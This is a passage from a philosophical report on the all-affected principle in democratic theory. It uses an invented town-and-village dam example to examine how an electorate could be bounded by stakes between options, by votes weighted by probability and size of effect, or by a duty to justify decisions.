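Much of this trouble would go away if there were a principled limit on what counts as possible. Excluding logically or physically impossible outcomes helps very little, because the town could send its $1,000 to any living person. The limit has to exclude things the town could do but won't, or may not.

Counting only politically realistic options would favour whoever got the vote first, because what is realistic depends on who already has power. If the villagers have never had a vote, a dam that would help them may never be a serious proposal in the town. Under a rule that counted only serious proposals, they would then not qualify as possibly affected and would still have no vote, which would keep their dam off the agenda. This would bring back the loop that Goodin's formula was meant to remove.

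Legal powers set a firmer limit. A water board that may spend money only on local pipes can't send it abroad, so distant strangers have no claim to vote for its members. This seems the most promising way to keep the electorate small, and it matches how people ordinarily think about public bodies. But an earlier decision gave the board its powers, and that decision also affected people outside the area. Different powers might have let the board share its water with a neighbouring valley, so people there can argue that they should have had a say in what the board may do.

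Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue that a decision can be democratic even if democratic votes didn't produce all the rules behind it. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, lays down a rule that guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue about a decision. The people then debate the decision and vote unanimously. The vote is still democratic, even though nobody voted for the rule. On this view, the water board's decisions can be democratic although its powers came from somewhere else. This stops the regress, but it doesn't answer the neighbours' complaint that the grant of powers affected them and they had no say in it. A supporter of the all-affected principle has to take that complaint seriously.

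Goodin could also discount options that are very unlikely to win or even to reach the ballot. A probability cut-off would exclude most of the world from most decisions, but he would have to explain why he set it at one in a hundred and not one in a thousand. Without a cut-off, every recipient of the town's imaginary $1,000 would keep a claim, though a very small one.

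## Fixing the electorate by what is at stake between the options

Goodin's electorate includes the whole world because he counts options that nobody has proposed. Arrhenius counts only the options that people are actually choosing between. On his view, a person has something at stake, and should have some influence over the choice, if and only if those options differ in value for her.

### Miller's two policies

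Arrhenius puts numbers on Miller's case of group X, whose choice may or may not harm group Y. They measure whatever interests turn out to matter for a right to a say:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Miller measures effects against the situation before the decision. If Y was at 0 in that situation, only Policy 1 affects Y, and the circle follows. Arrhenius thinks this is an uncharitable reading of the principle and compares the policies with each other instead. Y does 10 units worse under Policy 1 than under Policy 2, and this difference is the same whichever policy wins. X has 5 units at stake. Both groups therefore belong in the electorate, and the official who draws up the roll doesn't have to predict the vote.

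Choosing Policy 2 spares Y a loss of 10, and Y has good reason to care about that, even if the policy seems to do nothing to Y. Someone drowning in a pool has the same kind of reason to care whether a passer-by saves him or buys a candy bar.

The test is easy to state in the notation used for the dam. Let O be the agenda, and let v(i, o) be the value of option o for person i. Her stake is the difference between her best and her worst outcome on the agenda:

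stake of i = highest v(i, o) − lowest v(i, o), for the options o in O.

The electorate, D(O), consists of everyone whose stake is greater than zero. The earlier condition, S = A(f(S)), had the electorate's own choice on its right-hand side. The new condition, S = D(O), does not, so for any given agenda it has exactly one solution, whatever people prefer and however they vote. The electorate is empty if the options are equally good for everyone, but then it doesn't matter who decides. An official still has to know what each option would do to people, which may be hard, but she no longer has to know which option will win.

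The test compares each person's outcome under one option only with her own outcomes under the others. Nobody has to judge whether 10 units for Y matter more than 5 for X, at least when deciding who gets any say at all. Y's position before the decision doesn't matter either, since adding 100 to both of Y's numbers would leave Y's stake at 10. People whom every option would harm equally therefore get no say.

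### The same electorate whoever wins

In all three dam cases, everyone in the town and the village would fare differently if the dam were built than if the old one were repaired, so both places always get a vote. This gives a self-consistent electorate even in the case of the eight villagers whom the new dam would harm, which had none before. When they defeated the dam, the comparison with the status quo implied that they should not have voted. If we compare the two options instead, they were entitled to vote because the new dam would have left them worse off than the repair. The official in the nuclear test case can likewise merge her two lists, and Stockholm's residents and commuters were both entitled to vote on the toll whether or not they would have kept it.

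The test also works for decisions to do nothing. As Lagerspetz points out, standard accounts of causation don't treat non-events as links in a causal chain, so a purely causal notion of effect is hard to apply when a government declines to act. *Voice and Vote*, a thesis on democratic legitimacy, gives the example of social housing. If the government doesn't provide it, people on low incomes suffer, and if it does, realtors may have to accept lower prices. The thesis uses this example to argue that the "actually affected" version of the principle is incoherent. But doing nothing is an option with its own outcome, and each group does better under one option than under the other, so both have a stake.

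### Between actual and possible effects

Miller presented defenders of the principle with a choice between circularity and a universal electorate. Arrhenius calls this a false dichotomy, because defenders can include the people whose interests are actually at stake in the decision at hand. He leaves out those whose interests "would have been at stake if we were in another choice situation".

His position is closer to Goodin's than it first appears. *Voice and Vote* quotes Goodin's 2007 claim that people are affected by "the range of alternative courses of action" as well as by the one chosen. For many agendas, the two approaches pick out the same people. If the status quo is one of the options, anyone whom another option would make better or worse off has a stake, because she would fare differently under that option than under the status quo. Conversely, anyone with a stake must fare differently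 under at least one option than she does now. So D(O), the set of people with a stake, is the same as E(O), the set of people whom at least one option would affect. If the status quo isn't available, E(O) may also include people whom every option would make better or worse off by the same amount.

The disagreement is therefore about which options to count. Lagerspetz argues that anyone who wants to use the principle to draw boundaries must block Goodin's universal conclusion or find another version of the principle that rests on the same intuitions. The difference test supports his intuition that a choice between an option affecting A and one affecting B concerns both. It also blocks the step from that intuition to including all of humanity. Arrhenius can agree that the town could have given its spare $1,000 to any stranger and still deny that stranger a vote, because giving him the money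 wasn't one of the options. This answers Lagerspetz if the agenda can be taken as given.

In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, Owen defends the "all actually affected" wording and then turns to how to specify the choice set, the options to which the principle applies. Anyone who adopts the difference test has to do this too, because the test gives a definite electorate for each choice set but doesn't determine which choice set to use.

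### Whether others may decide how you vote

Casting a vote is itself a choice between options, which seems to lead to a regress that at first troubled Arrhenius. Suppose your vote will settle whether A or B wins, and I would be better off under A. Then how you vote affects me, so I should apparently have a say in it, perhaps through a ballot on how you vote. Someone may hold the deciding vote in that ballot too, which would call for a third ballot, and so on.

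Arrhenius's first reply is that controlling one's own vote is a fundamental interest, like freedom of speech, so each voter should have the final say over it, though other people can still influence her by argument. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* considers a similar restriction, under which the principle would not apply to personal autonomy rights, such as the right to decide whom to marry. Arrhenius's reply depends on a theory of which interests matter and how much, and Arrhenius admits that this theory still has to be worked out.

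His second reply needs less theory. Three people choose between A and B:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three people has one unit at stake, so each gets one vote. Person 2 votes for A and person 3 for B, which leaves person 1 with the deciding vote. If all three then vote on how person 1 should vote, one result leads to A and the other to B, so each again has one unit at stake and gets one vote. The second ballot merely repeats the first, and Arrhenius concludes that the regress is spurious.

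The point holds for larger groups. In a simple majority vote with an odd number of voters, one person can have the deciding vote only if the others are evenly divided. If the group then held a ballot on how she should vote, and the others voted the same way again, she would break that tie too, so nobody gains anything by demanding such a ballot. If she doesn't have the deciding vote, her choice doesn't change the outcome, so nobody else has a stake in it.

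This assumes that the first ballot had the right electorate. If only the townspeople vote on the dam, and one of them has the deciding vote, a second ballot open to everyone with a stake would bring in the eight villagers, who could then instruct that voter to choose repair. The second ballot would make a difference, but only because the first wrongly left the villagers out.

### An option that nobody wants

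The numbers and rows in the table for Miller's case are both assumed. The numbers are open to dispute. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* objects that any account of what affects people depends on a disputable theory of interests, and that constituting a demos is itself a decision that affects people. Arrhenius would use evidence and argument to settle which theory is right. But since reasonable people will disagree, he also suggests that everyone might vote once on what counts as a relevant effect, with the result applying to all later decisions. He accepts that such a vote is impossible in practice and offers it as an ideal to approximate.

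A single vote couldn't settle the rows, because every decision has its own agenda. Suppose somebody adds a third policy to Arrhenius's two, and that it would harm a group Z that the first two policies leave alone:

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

Policy 3 is worse than Policy 2 for X and Z, and no better for Y, so nobody has a reason to prefer it. Yet it gives Z a stake of 3 and brings Z into the electorate. Z then helps decide between Policies 1 and 2, although Z has nothing at stake between them.

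A defender could reply that it is normal for moral judgements to depend on what else is possible. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, imagines saving one of a stranger's arms at great cost to oneself. This may be heroic, but if one could save both arms at the same cost, it would be wrong to save only one. So a principle isn't incoherent just because its verdict changes when someone adds an option. In Parfit's case, however, the added option is better for the stranger, which is a good reason to think differently about saving one arm. Everyone can ignore Policy 3, so it is hard to see why adding it should give Z a vote on the other two policies.

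Adding such an option can also change the result. In the case of the village of eight that the new dam would harm, repair wins by eight votes to five when only the villagers and the five townspeople vote. The town clerk, who wants the new dam, then adds another way of repairing the old one, which needs an access road through a hamlet of four people. This option would disturb the hamlet, cost the town more and do nothing for the village, so nobody votes for it. But the hamlet's four residents now have a stake, so they get to vote. They don't mind whether the town builds the new dam or repairs the old one without the road, and they side with their friends in the town. The new dam wins by nine votes to eight.

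Adding an option cannot reduce anyone's stake, because the gap between a person's best and worst outcomes can only grow or stay the same. An agenda-setter who wants more voters can therefore add an option that would hurt or help the people they want to include. One who wants fewer can remove options, as the clerk would do by taking the new dam off the ballot.

The obvious way to stop the clerk is to ignore any option that is worse than another for some people and better for none. This rule would eliminate both Policy 3 and the road, but the clerk could get around it by running the road across his cousin's land and paying the cousin well for it. The road would then be better for the cousin than an ordinary repair.

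A more effective rule would compare options two at a time and count only the votes of people who have a stake in that comparison. The hamlet would have no vote between the new dam and an ordinary repair, so repair would win eight to five, as it did before the clerk interfered. The drawback, as in ordinary majority voting, is that with three or more options, each may lose to some other, leaving no winner. The rule also doesn't help people whose preferred option never reaches the ballot.

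### Where the agenda comes from

The simplest answer is that the agenda consists of whatever is formally proposed. Anyone can check what is on a ballot paper, which leaves little room for argument about who has a stake in what. But this gives the most power to whoever writes the ballot. Besides adding and removing options, the clerk could bring the hamlet into the electorate by combining the dam with an unrelated measure, such as closing the hamlet's bus route.

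Arrhenius counts control over the alternatives on the ballot as a form of influence, and he says affected people might be owed the right to make proposals. The principle therefore gives grounds for objecting to the clerk's monopoly. It is less clear who should share his power. If anyone may make a proposal, people can give themselves a vote by proposing something that would affect them. For example, a stranger on another continent could propose that the town send him its spare $1,000. If only people with a stake in the agenda may make proposals, someone must first decide who has a stake, and that again depends on which proposals they would make.

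Another answer is to count all feasible options, whether or not anyone has proposed them. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that "the state has legal authority and capacity to take". He offers this as an alternative to both the standard principle and the version that counts every possible decision. If the town is legally allowed to build a new dam and can afford one, the villagers belong in its electorate even when the ballot lists only repairs, so the clerk would lose his power to exclude them.

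The proposal doesn't solve the problem of the hamlet, though. The town presumably has the authority and the money to build a road there at any time, so the four residents would always be in the electorate, and the new dam would win without any help from the clerk. A council could also change the electorate by changing what it is able to do. If it committed its whole budget to a long contract, it could no longer build a dam, and the villagers might lose their claim. This is harder and more visible than striking a line from a ballot paper, which counts in favour of the proposal.

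The agenda could instead contain only options that have real support. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) describes a procedure by Stuart White. Roughly, if enough citizens sign a petition for a bill, the communities affected must set up a citizens' assembly, which examines the proposal and decides what, if anything, to put to a referendum. White intends the procedure for constitutional amendments, and the chapter suggests it as a starting point for referendums on boundaries.

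Requiring a petition would normally keep the road off the ballot, since nobody wants it. But the five townspeople might sign one because it would bring their friends into the electorate. The outcome also depends on how many signatures are needed and who may sign. If only the town's citizens can sign, the eight villagers who would gain from a new dam may never get it onto the ballot. If the villagers can sign too, they can force a vote and take part in it. But opening the petition to everyone on Earth would let any large group of outsiders force a vote on how the town spends its money, and take part in that vote.

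White's assembly could reject such proposals, and it could also reject the road if it saw what the townspeople were doing. It would then have much of the power that the clerk had, so the choice of its members would matter a great deal. Comparing the petitioners' bill with existing law at least gives "the communities affected" a definite meaning at that stage. But if the assembly rewrites the bill, the new version may affect different communities.

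Under each of these rules, someone still has power over who is in the electorate. A petition that people outside the town can sign probably gives any one person the least power, because changing the agenda requires many allies. But this argument is about institutions and doesn't follow from the idea of having something at stake.

### Options whose results depend on the voters

So far, each option has had a fixed outcome. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with critics that the principle wrongly suggests "a single set of choices among a clear set of options". For example, many people who voted against Scottish independence in 2014 later argued, reasonably in the chapter's view, that they would have voted differently had they taken into account the result of the referendum on leaving the European Union. The consequences of staying in the United Kingdom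 depended on that later vote by a much larger electorate. To work out what anyone had at stake in 2014, an official would have had to predict its result.

Elections can create a worse problem, because what the winner does may depend on who could vote. Suppose the town is electing a mayor, and the new dam would harm the eight villagers. If only the townspeople can vote, both candidates promise to build it. They differ over local taxes, but the villagers would fare equally badly under either, so they have no stake and the town is the right electorate. If the villagers can vote too, one candidate seeks their support by promising to repair the old dam instead. The villagers would now fare better under that candidate, so they have a stake and the right electorate is the town and village together.

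Both electorates are self-consistent, just as they were when the village stood to gain from the dam. Comparing the options removed the circularity only because the options and their outcomes were the same for every electorate. When candidates adapt to the voters, the stakes depend on who votes, and S appears on both sides of the equation again. Describing the options as policies instead of candidates doesn't remove the circularity, because the electorate then determines which policies are on offer.

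The *Boundaries* chapter proposes looking at lasting decision-making structures instead of single decisions. It holds that a structure rightly has social power only if the people subjected to that power have sufficient influence over it. Social power here means the ability, based on shared beliefs, to make people do what they otherwise would not. If the town's control of the river counts as power over the village, the villagers have a claim to influence even when both candidates would treat them the same way. But the chapter doesn't specify how much influence is sufficient in a particular case, so the villagers might be owed a vote for mayor or only a hearing before the council.

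## Weighting votes by probability and size of effect

A person with a stake in a decision could be given a full vote, a small fraction of one or only a hearing. A natural proposal is that her influence should grow with her stake. This would soften Goodin's conclusion that virtually everyone should vote on virtually everything, because a stranger with almost nothing at stake would get almost no say.

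### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure a person's stake by how differently the options would affect her interests, meaning her flourishing as a whole and not just her finances. In their view, strong feelings about an issue don't entitle her to extra power. They point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, usually one for each member of the demos and zero for everyone else.

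Their first argument appeals to equal respect. Equal votes show equal respect when people have about the same at stake, but when stakes differ greatly, equal votes subject the people who care most to the will of people the matter hardly concerns. The second argument appeals to autonomy. A person should decide alone what to believe or where to live, because only she has a stake in it. By extension, when a matter concerns several people, those with more at stake should have more control over it.

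The third argument is a small theorem about results. Suppose people vote between options x and y, and each votes for the option that is better for her. Let I(x) measure how well x serves a person's interests, and give her this many votes:

weight = the absolute value of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)).

Here f is a function that can give more importance to a gain when the person is badly off. The votes for x equal the total gain its supporters would get from x, and the votes for y equal the total gain its supporters would get from y. So x wins exactly when the sum of f(I) over all the voters is higher under x. In Arrhenius's table for Miller's case, if groups X and Y are treated as one person each and f leaves the numbers unchanged, X casts 5 votes for Policy 1 and Y casts 10 for Policy 2. Policy 2 wins, and it also has the higher total, 5 against 0.

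The weights must be calculated separately for each pair of options. Someone may care a great deal about A versus B and hardly at all about B versus C, so an average would be wrong for both. This method prevents the town clerk's trick with the road through the hamlet, as did the earlier rule of comparing options two at a time. But that rule could leave every option beaten by some other. Weighting can't, because the option with the higher total wins each comparison, and totals can always be ranked from highest to lowest.

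The drawback of weighting votes by size of effect is that it requires a comparison between people, which Arrhenius's difference test avoided. Someone has to judge that an effect of 10 units on Y is really twice as large as an effect of 5 units on X.

One objection is that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option, so there would be no need for a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that we can know how much a decision affects people without knowing which option they favour. An official may know, for example, that a new road junction would greatly change life in a village but not whether the villagers want it. This is right for many decisions. But when it is also obvious which option everyone favours, the vote adds no information, and the case for holding it has to rest on respect and autonomy.

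Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes also doesn't guarantee them power in proportion to their stakes. A person with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never change the result, because any two of the others form a majority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and apply proportionality to votes rather than to power, noting that the difference is small in large electorates.

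### Other ways to set the weights

Angell and Huseby defend a similar rule, under which a person's share of the votes equals her share of the decision's total effect on people's interests. They base it on autonomy rather than on maximizing any total. In their example, A, B and C vote on three proposals, each of which would greatly benefit a different one of them and slightly bother the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one, so everyone loses the vote that matters most to her. If each proposal affects its beneficiary more than the other two people combined, weighted votes pass all three.

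They compare this rule with two rivals. Goodin and Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power, which each person could divide among the decisions that affect her. Someone who owned property in both Australia and the United States could vote in both places, but would cast only a fraction of a vote in each, so buying more property would not increase her total voting power.

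Angell and Huseby reply with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and so gains an interest in Australia's border rules. Since France is the more powerful country, Albert's French vote already gives him more power over the world. To keep the totals equal, Australia would have to give him less say than Brita, although its decisions affect them equally. This seems unfair. However, the equal-total scheme is more practical in one respect, because officials need to know less about people's lives. Angell and Huseby grant this but set it aside, because Goodin and Tanasoca present their scheme as an ideal.

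The other rival is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's own version, which uses f to give extra weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. Angell and Huseby interpret a person's stake in this scheme as the gap between what she has and what she ought to have. They object that someone whose life plans depend on a decision could have less say than someone it barely affects, if the second person is slightly worse off than he should be and the first is not.

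This objection doesn't fit the formula, which bases a person's weight on the difference the decision makes to them. If f is the square root, a person with 100 units who could lose 36 gets 2 votes, since the square roots of 100 and 64 are 10 and 8. A poorer person with 81 units who could lose one gets about 0.06 votes. Poverty does raise a person's weight, because someone with only 36 units who could lose them all would get 6 votes, but it can't give a large say to someone with almost nothing at stake.

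Angell and Huseby's other objections are stronger. The theorem assumes that people vote for what is good for them, but badly off voters might use their extra votes to elect someone who makes them worse off. People also disagree about what justice requires, and the choice of f would settle part of that disagreement before anyone had voted, even though people should decide such questions together. Angell and Huseby's own rule partly shares this problem. They hold that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, so that the interests of such people often count as stronger, and voters could reasonably dispute that too.

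### A small risk to many people

So far we have assumed that each option's effects are certain. Arrhenius suggests that if we take probabilities into account, people's influence should match the probability that their interests are at stake. He expects that most people would then have little or no influence over most decisions.

In an example made up for this report, a town of 100 people is deciding whether to open a chemical works. Each townsperson would certainly gain 5 units from it. Another 1,000 people live downwind, and each would face a 1 percent chance of losing 10 units. Each downwind resident's expected loss is therefore 0.1 units, and their combined expected loss is 100 units, compared with a gain of 500 for the town.

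| Rule | Residents' share of the votes | Outsiders' share | Result if all vote their interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for everyone possibly affected | 9% | 91% | The works stays closed |
| Votes in proportion to expected stakes | 83% | 17% | The works opens |
| One vote for everyone with at least a 5% chance of being affected | 100% | 0% | The works opens |

Under the first rule, people who each face a small risk defeat a proposal that would do five times more good than expected harm. Weighting votes by expected stakes avoids this and still leaves the outsiders some influence, since they can decide the result if the residents divide more evenly than 60 to 40.

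The threshold is simpler, since officials only have to sort people into two groups, but it ignores both the size of a loss and the number of people who face it. If 10,000 people lived downwind, their expected loss would be twice the town's gain, yet they would get no votes. A small change in risk can also shift many votes under the threshold. If the risk rose from 4 to 6 percent, the outsiders' share of the vote would jump from 0 to 91 percent. If votes were weighted by expected stakes, it would rise from 44 to 55 percent.

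A town could also get around the threshold by dividing a dangerous plan into smaller ones. Ten works, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an accident, would together have almost a 10 percent chance of at least one. If the town voted on them one at a time, it would never have to consult anyone downwind.

A different kind of threshold would avoid this. *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung 2013) gives people influence over any organization whose decisions "regularly or deeply affect" their important interests. The town's ten votes then count as part of one pattern, and a single decision can be enough if its effect is deep. But someone still has to judge how regular or how deep the effects must be, and a rare accident that may never happen doesn't clearly count as either a regular or a deep effect.

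### The chance that an option wins

The 1 percent in the example is the chance that the works would harm an outsider if the town opened it. If the chance that the town will open it is 50 percent, an outsider's overall chance of being harmed is half a percent. The chance of harm once the works is open depends on things like chemistry and the wind, but the chance that the town opens it depends on who votes, so any rule that uses that chance to set the weights is circular again.

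Writers don't always make clear which probability they mean. Arrhenius presumably means the first, because his difference test gives the same stakes whichever option wins. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) defines stakes in a democratic decision as the range of interests affected by "plausible outcomes" of the process. An outcome might be implausible either because it couldn't happen or because the voters would never choose it.

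The second probability is tempting because it would shrink Goodin's universal electorate. Any stranger to whom the town could send its spare $1,000 would certainly receive it if the town chose him, so the first probability doesn't reduce his stake. Since $1,000 would mean more to many of these strangers than to the town, a weighted vote between keeping it and sending it to one of them might well favor the stranger. His claim seems negligible because the town is very unlikely ever to choose him. Arrhenius can exclude him because giving him the money isn't on the agenda, but anyone who wants to shrink the electorate by weighting alone needs the second probability.

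The resulting circle may still have a solution. In the dam example, five townspeople want to build a dam that would harm eight villagers, and no electorate consists of exactly the people its decision would affect. The calculation here is again this report's own. Suppose that every effect is equally large, and that the town and village decide by drawing one vote at random, with each vote's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight. The chance of building then equals the townspeople's share of the total weight.

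Both options affect the townspeople, so each of them has a weight of 1. Only building affects the villagers, so each villager's weight, w, is the chance of building. The builders have 5 votes and their opponents have 8w, which gives

w = 5 / (5 + 8w).

The solution is w ≈ 0.54. The villagers then have about 4.3 votes in total and the town has 5, so the chance of building is 54 percent, the same probability used to set the villagers' weights. The solution is unique because raising w increases the left-hand side and reduces the right-hand side.

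No value of w works under ordinary majority rule. If 8w is less than 5, the dam wins and w should have been 1. If 8w is more than 5, repair wins and w should have been 0. A tie requires w to be 5/8, but a fair coin toss would make the chance of building 1/2. The lottery has a solution because a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the chance of building. Majority rule may also have a solution for an official who isn't sure how people will vote, since her estimate of that chance may also change gradually.

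Fung distinguishes two features in Goodin's charge of incoherence, endogeneity (his term for the loop between the electorate and its decision) and indeterminacy. He denies that either is a good reason to call a political arrangement incoherent. The lottery supports him on endogeneity, because the villagers' weights depend on the result and still have a definite value.

The weights can still be indeterminate, however. If the eight villagers would gain from the dam and the town prefers repair, the equation becomes w = 8w / (5 + 8w), which has two solutions, 0 and 3/8. At 0, the villagers have no votes and the dam has no chance. At 3/8, they have three votes between them and the dam has a 3/8 chance. There is some reason to prefer the second solution, since an official who starts with even a slight chance of building and keeps recalculating will converge on it.

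Even where there is a single solution, the discount treats the villagers badly. In the case where the dam would harm them, the chance of building it would be 5/13, or 38 percent, if each villager had a full vote. The discount raises that chance to 54 percent only because the villagers might succeed in stopping the dam, and people shouldn't lose votes because their votes might protect them. It therefore seems better to use only the chance that an option would affect someone if chosen. Each villager then has a full vote and the calculation is no longer circular, but the weights don't exclude eight billion strangers, so a limit on the agenda is needed to do that.

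### Who estimates the stakes

An official who knows how each option would affect people, and how likely those effects are, can set the weights before the vote. But in the chemical works example, her estimate may decide the result. The outsiders lose if she puts the risk at 1 percent and win if she puts it at 6 percent. The town has a strong interest in appointing someone who will choose the lower figure.

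People may also disagree about the risk itself. Supporters of the works think they are safe, and many opponents do not. The official would then give the opponents fewer votes because she disagrees with them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on their own reasonably informed beliefs about the facts, but that doesn't help the opponents if someone else's beliefs have already determined how many votes they have.

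Asking people how much they have at stake doesn't help much either. If their reports determine the weights, everyone has a reason to exaggerate, whereas with fixed weights and only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. Weyl notes in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making* that it is generally impossible to get people to reveal the scale of their utilities without payments. But payments would favor the rich, who can more easily afford to buy influence. Officials could investigate people's circumstances instead, but Angell and Huseby acknowledge that gathering the data might intrude too far on privacy.

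A defender can reply that every version of the all-affected principle needs some estimate of who would be affected, and that weighting at least allows for rough ones. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it matters that people with more at stake have more power, but they don't insist on exact proportions. For the chemical works, a panel appointed jointly by the town and the people downwind could place each group in one of a few broad bands. That would be fairer than leaving the estimate to the town, although the two sides would first have to agree on how many seats each should have.

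### Tiny chances of enormous losses

An accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant was unlikely but could have been catastrophic for Copenhagen. A 5 percent probability threshold would have given the Danes no say, whereas weighting votes by expected stakes would have given them some influence, perhaps more than Arrhenius's remark about most people's influence suggests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town of 100 wants to build a reactor instead of a chemical works. A million people live nearby, and each would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.01 units per person, so each neighbour would get 1/500 as many votes as a resident. But the neighbours' expected losses add up to 10,000 units, against the town's gain of 500, so together they would outvote the town with 95 percent of the votes, even though each neighbour would have almost no influence individually.

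This seems right for a reactor, since the neighbours stand to lose far more than the town would gain. The vote could also still be workable despite their numbers, because their city council could cast all their votes together.

Weighting votes by probability and size of effect is harder to accept when the danger is speculative. A one in a billion chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight expected deaths. If someone claims that the chemical works carries such a risk, and the official can't rule it out, the world's population could outvote the town. Anyone could then bring back something close to Goodin's universal electorate by describing a large enough disaster.

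One response is to accept the result. If the works did carry that risk, eight expected deaths would be a good reason to give outsiders most of the say, but it is hard to know whether to believe the number.

A better reply is that a stake is a difference between options. Opening the works might lead to disaster, but so might leaving it closed, so the official needs some evidence that opening it makes disaster more likely. For most far-fetched stories there is about as much reason to believe the opposite, so the difference in expected loss is close to zero. For a reactor there is evidence, so the neighbours keep their votes. Where the evidence is thin but points in one direction, the weights could depend heavily on the official's guess.

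Other limits work less well. If no one's loss could count for more than 1,000 units, a one in a billion chance of that loss for eight billion people would still add up to 8,000 units, far more than the town's 500. The official could ignore all chances below one in a million, but then the town could again divide a risk into many smaller ones. She could ignore everyone whose expected loss falls below some minimum, but a minimum of 0.05 units would exclude all million neighbours of the reactor, who bear nearly all of the expected harm. Any cut-off applied to people one by one can exclude a group that together has most of what is at stake.

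### The loss of equal votes

For many people, "one person, one vote" is what distinguishes a democracy from older systems that gave extra votes to property owners or the educated. Weighted votes seem to bring those systems back. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's scheme to give educated people several votes each, because knowing more doesn't give someone a right to represent other people's interests. They also refuse to rank ordinary adults by moral competence, partly because an official low standing would hurt people. Ranking people by their stakes seems less insulting, because stakes change from one decision to the next and no one would have a permanently lower rank. A person with few votes on the dam might have many on her local school.

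The more serious worry is that the rich would have more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that a sum of money is not the same as an interest. A few poor people who could lose a place their way of life depends on can have a stronger interest than a billionaire who could lose a large sum on one of many investments. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* similarly argues that a person with few resources has more at stake when bargaining over a particular agreement because she has less to fall back on. Still, Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people, having interests in more places, would have more influence than some poor people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the officials who set the weights can resist the habit of measuring losses in money.

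Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes may not require unequal votes in ordinary elections. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* justifies the equal vote by the rough equality of people's stakes across everything that a government decides. With equal votes, people can still put more effort into the issues that matter most to them and trade support with others who care about different ones. Federal systems also give local people more say over local matters. Abstention can help too. If 40 percent of voters have a lot at stake and the other 60 percent have little, the minority wins when all of its members vote and fewer than two-thirds of the majority do.

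These adjustments don't require an official to measure anyone's stake, so they are probably the best form of weighting for people who already share an electorate and face many decisions together. They don't help people outside the electorate. For example, a Dane willing to give way on every other Swedish issue in return for a say over Barsebäck had no Swedish vote to trade.

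## Reading the principle as a duty to justify decisions

People in Copenhagen had no vote over the Barsebäck nuclear plant, but they could still have asked the Swedish government why it had put the plant so close to their city. David Owen, a political philosopher, thinks the all-affected principle supports such a demand. After replying to Goodin's charge of incoherence, he argues in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* that a decision-maker has a duty to justify a decision to the people it affects, but that being affected doesn't entitle them to join the demos.

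### From interests to reasons

Owen examines two arguments for giving affected people a vote. One starts from interlinked interests, which Goodin used to explain why neighbours usually share an electorate. The other starts from the idea that power should track the interests of the people it affects, so that those who hold it can't do as they please. Owen concludes that both arguments support a duty to justify decisions but not a right to inclusion.

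The dam example shows where the arguments for inclusion fall short. The town shouldn't consider only itself, because its dam would harm the village downstream, but it could take full account of that harm without giving the villagers a vote. A vote also wouldn't ensure that the town's power tracked the villagers' interests, since five townspeople can outvote three villagers every time. A court that could halt construction until the town answered the villagers' objections might protect them better.

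Politicians often listen to people who have votes and ignore people who don't, which may be the best practical reason to extend the franchise. But on this argument, the vote is a means of being heard, so any other means that worked as well would do.

Owen's duty is stronger than the due consideration that Miller thinks most affected people can demand. A council can consider the villagers' interests in private, but to justify its decision it has to give reasons they can examine and dispute.

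The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a more demanding version of the idea in *Between Facts and Norms*, which appeared in English in 1996. According to his discourse principle, a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse, meaning a discussion in which people persuade each other with reasons rather than threats. His separate principle for legislation refers to the assent of citizens. The discourse principle therefore takes account of everyone a norm might affect when testing its validity, without making them all legislators.

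The discourse principle requires that people could agree to a decision, not that they vote for it, so a villager who rejects the dam out of spite doesn't make it unjustified. But one villager's unanswerable objection is enough to make it unjustified, even if everyone else is in favour. In this respect the principle protects people better than a majority vote, provided someone applies it honestly.

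### A justification for each option

An official needs a list of voters before she can hold a vote, but she can assign a duty of justification to each option separately. If A(o) is again the set of people whom option o would affect, the rule is:

if the town chooses o, it owes a justification to everyone in A(o).

The rule doesn't refer to f(S), the option that a given electorate would choose, so there is no equation to solve. The duty is straightforward even in the case where the new dam would harm the eight villagers and no electorate was self-consistent. Measured against the status quo, the town owes reasons to all thirteen people if it builds the new dam and to its own five residents if it repairs the old one. It can prepare both sets of reasons before anyone votes.

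Including too many people also does less damage when they are owed reasons instead of votes. Extra voters can outvote the people with something at stake, so the town would lose control of its spare $1,000 if the whole world could vote on it. Giving the council's reasons to extra people takes nothing away from those with a stake, and one published explanation might answer everybody, even if the whole world asked why the town kept the money.

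This advantage shrinks as the duty gets stronger. A million people with a right to be heard in person, or to challenge the council's reasons in court, could delay a decision indefinitely. The council would then need a rule about whose complaints to hear, and that rule might again have to depend on the size of people's stakes.

The timing of the hearing matters too. Owen returns to the subject in a later chapter, *Populus, demos and self-rule*, which responds to the political theorist Rainer Bauböck. Bauböck gives "actually affected interests" a claim to voice and requires decision-makers to hear them before deciding. But if the villagers' objections persuade the town to repair the old dam, the final decision doesn't affect them on the status quo comparison, so they had no claim to be heard before it was made.

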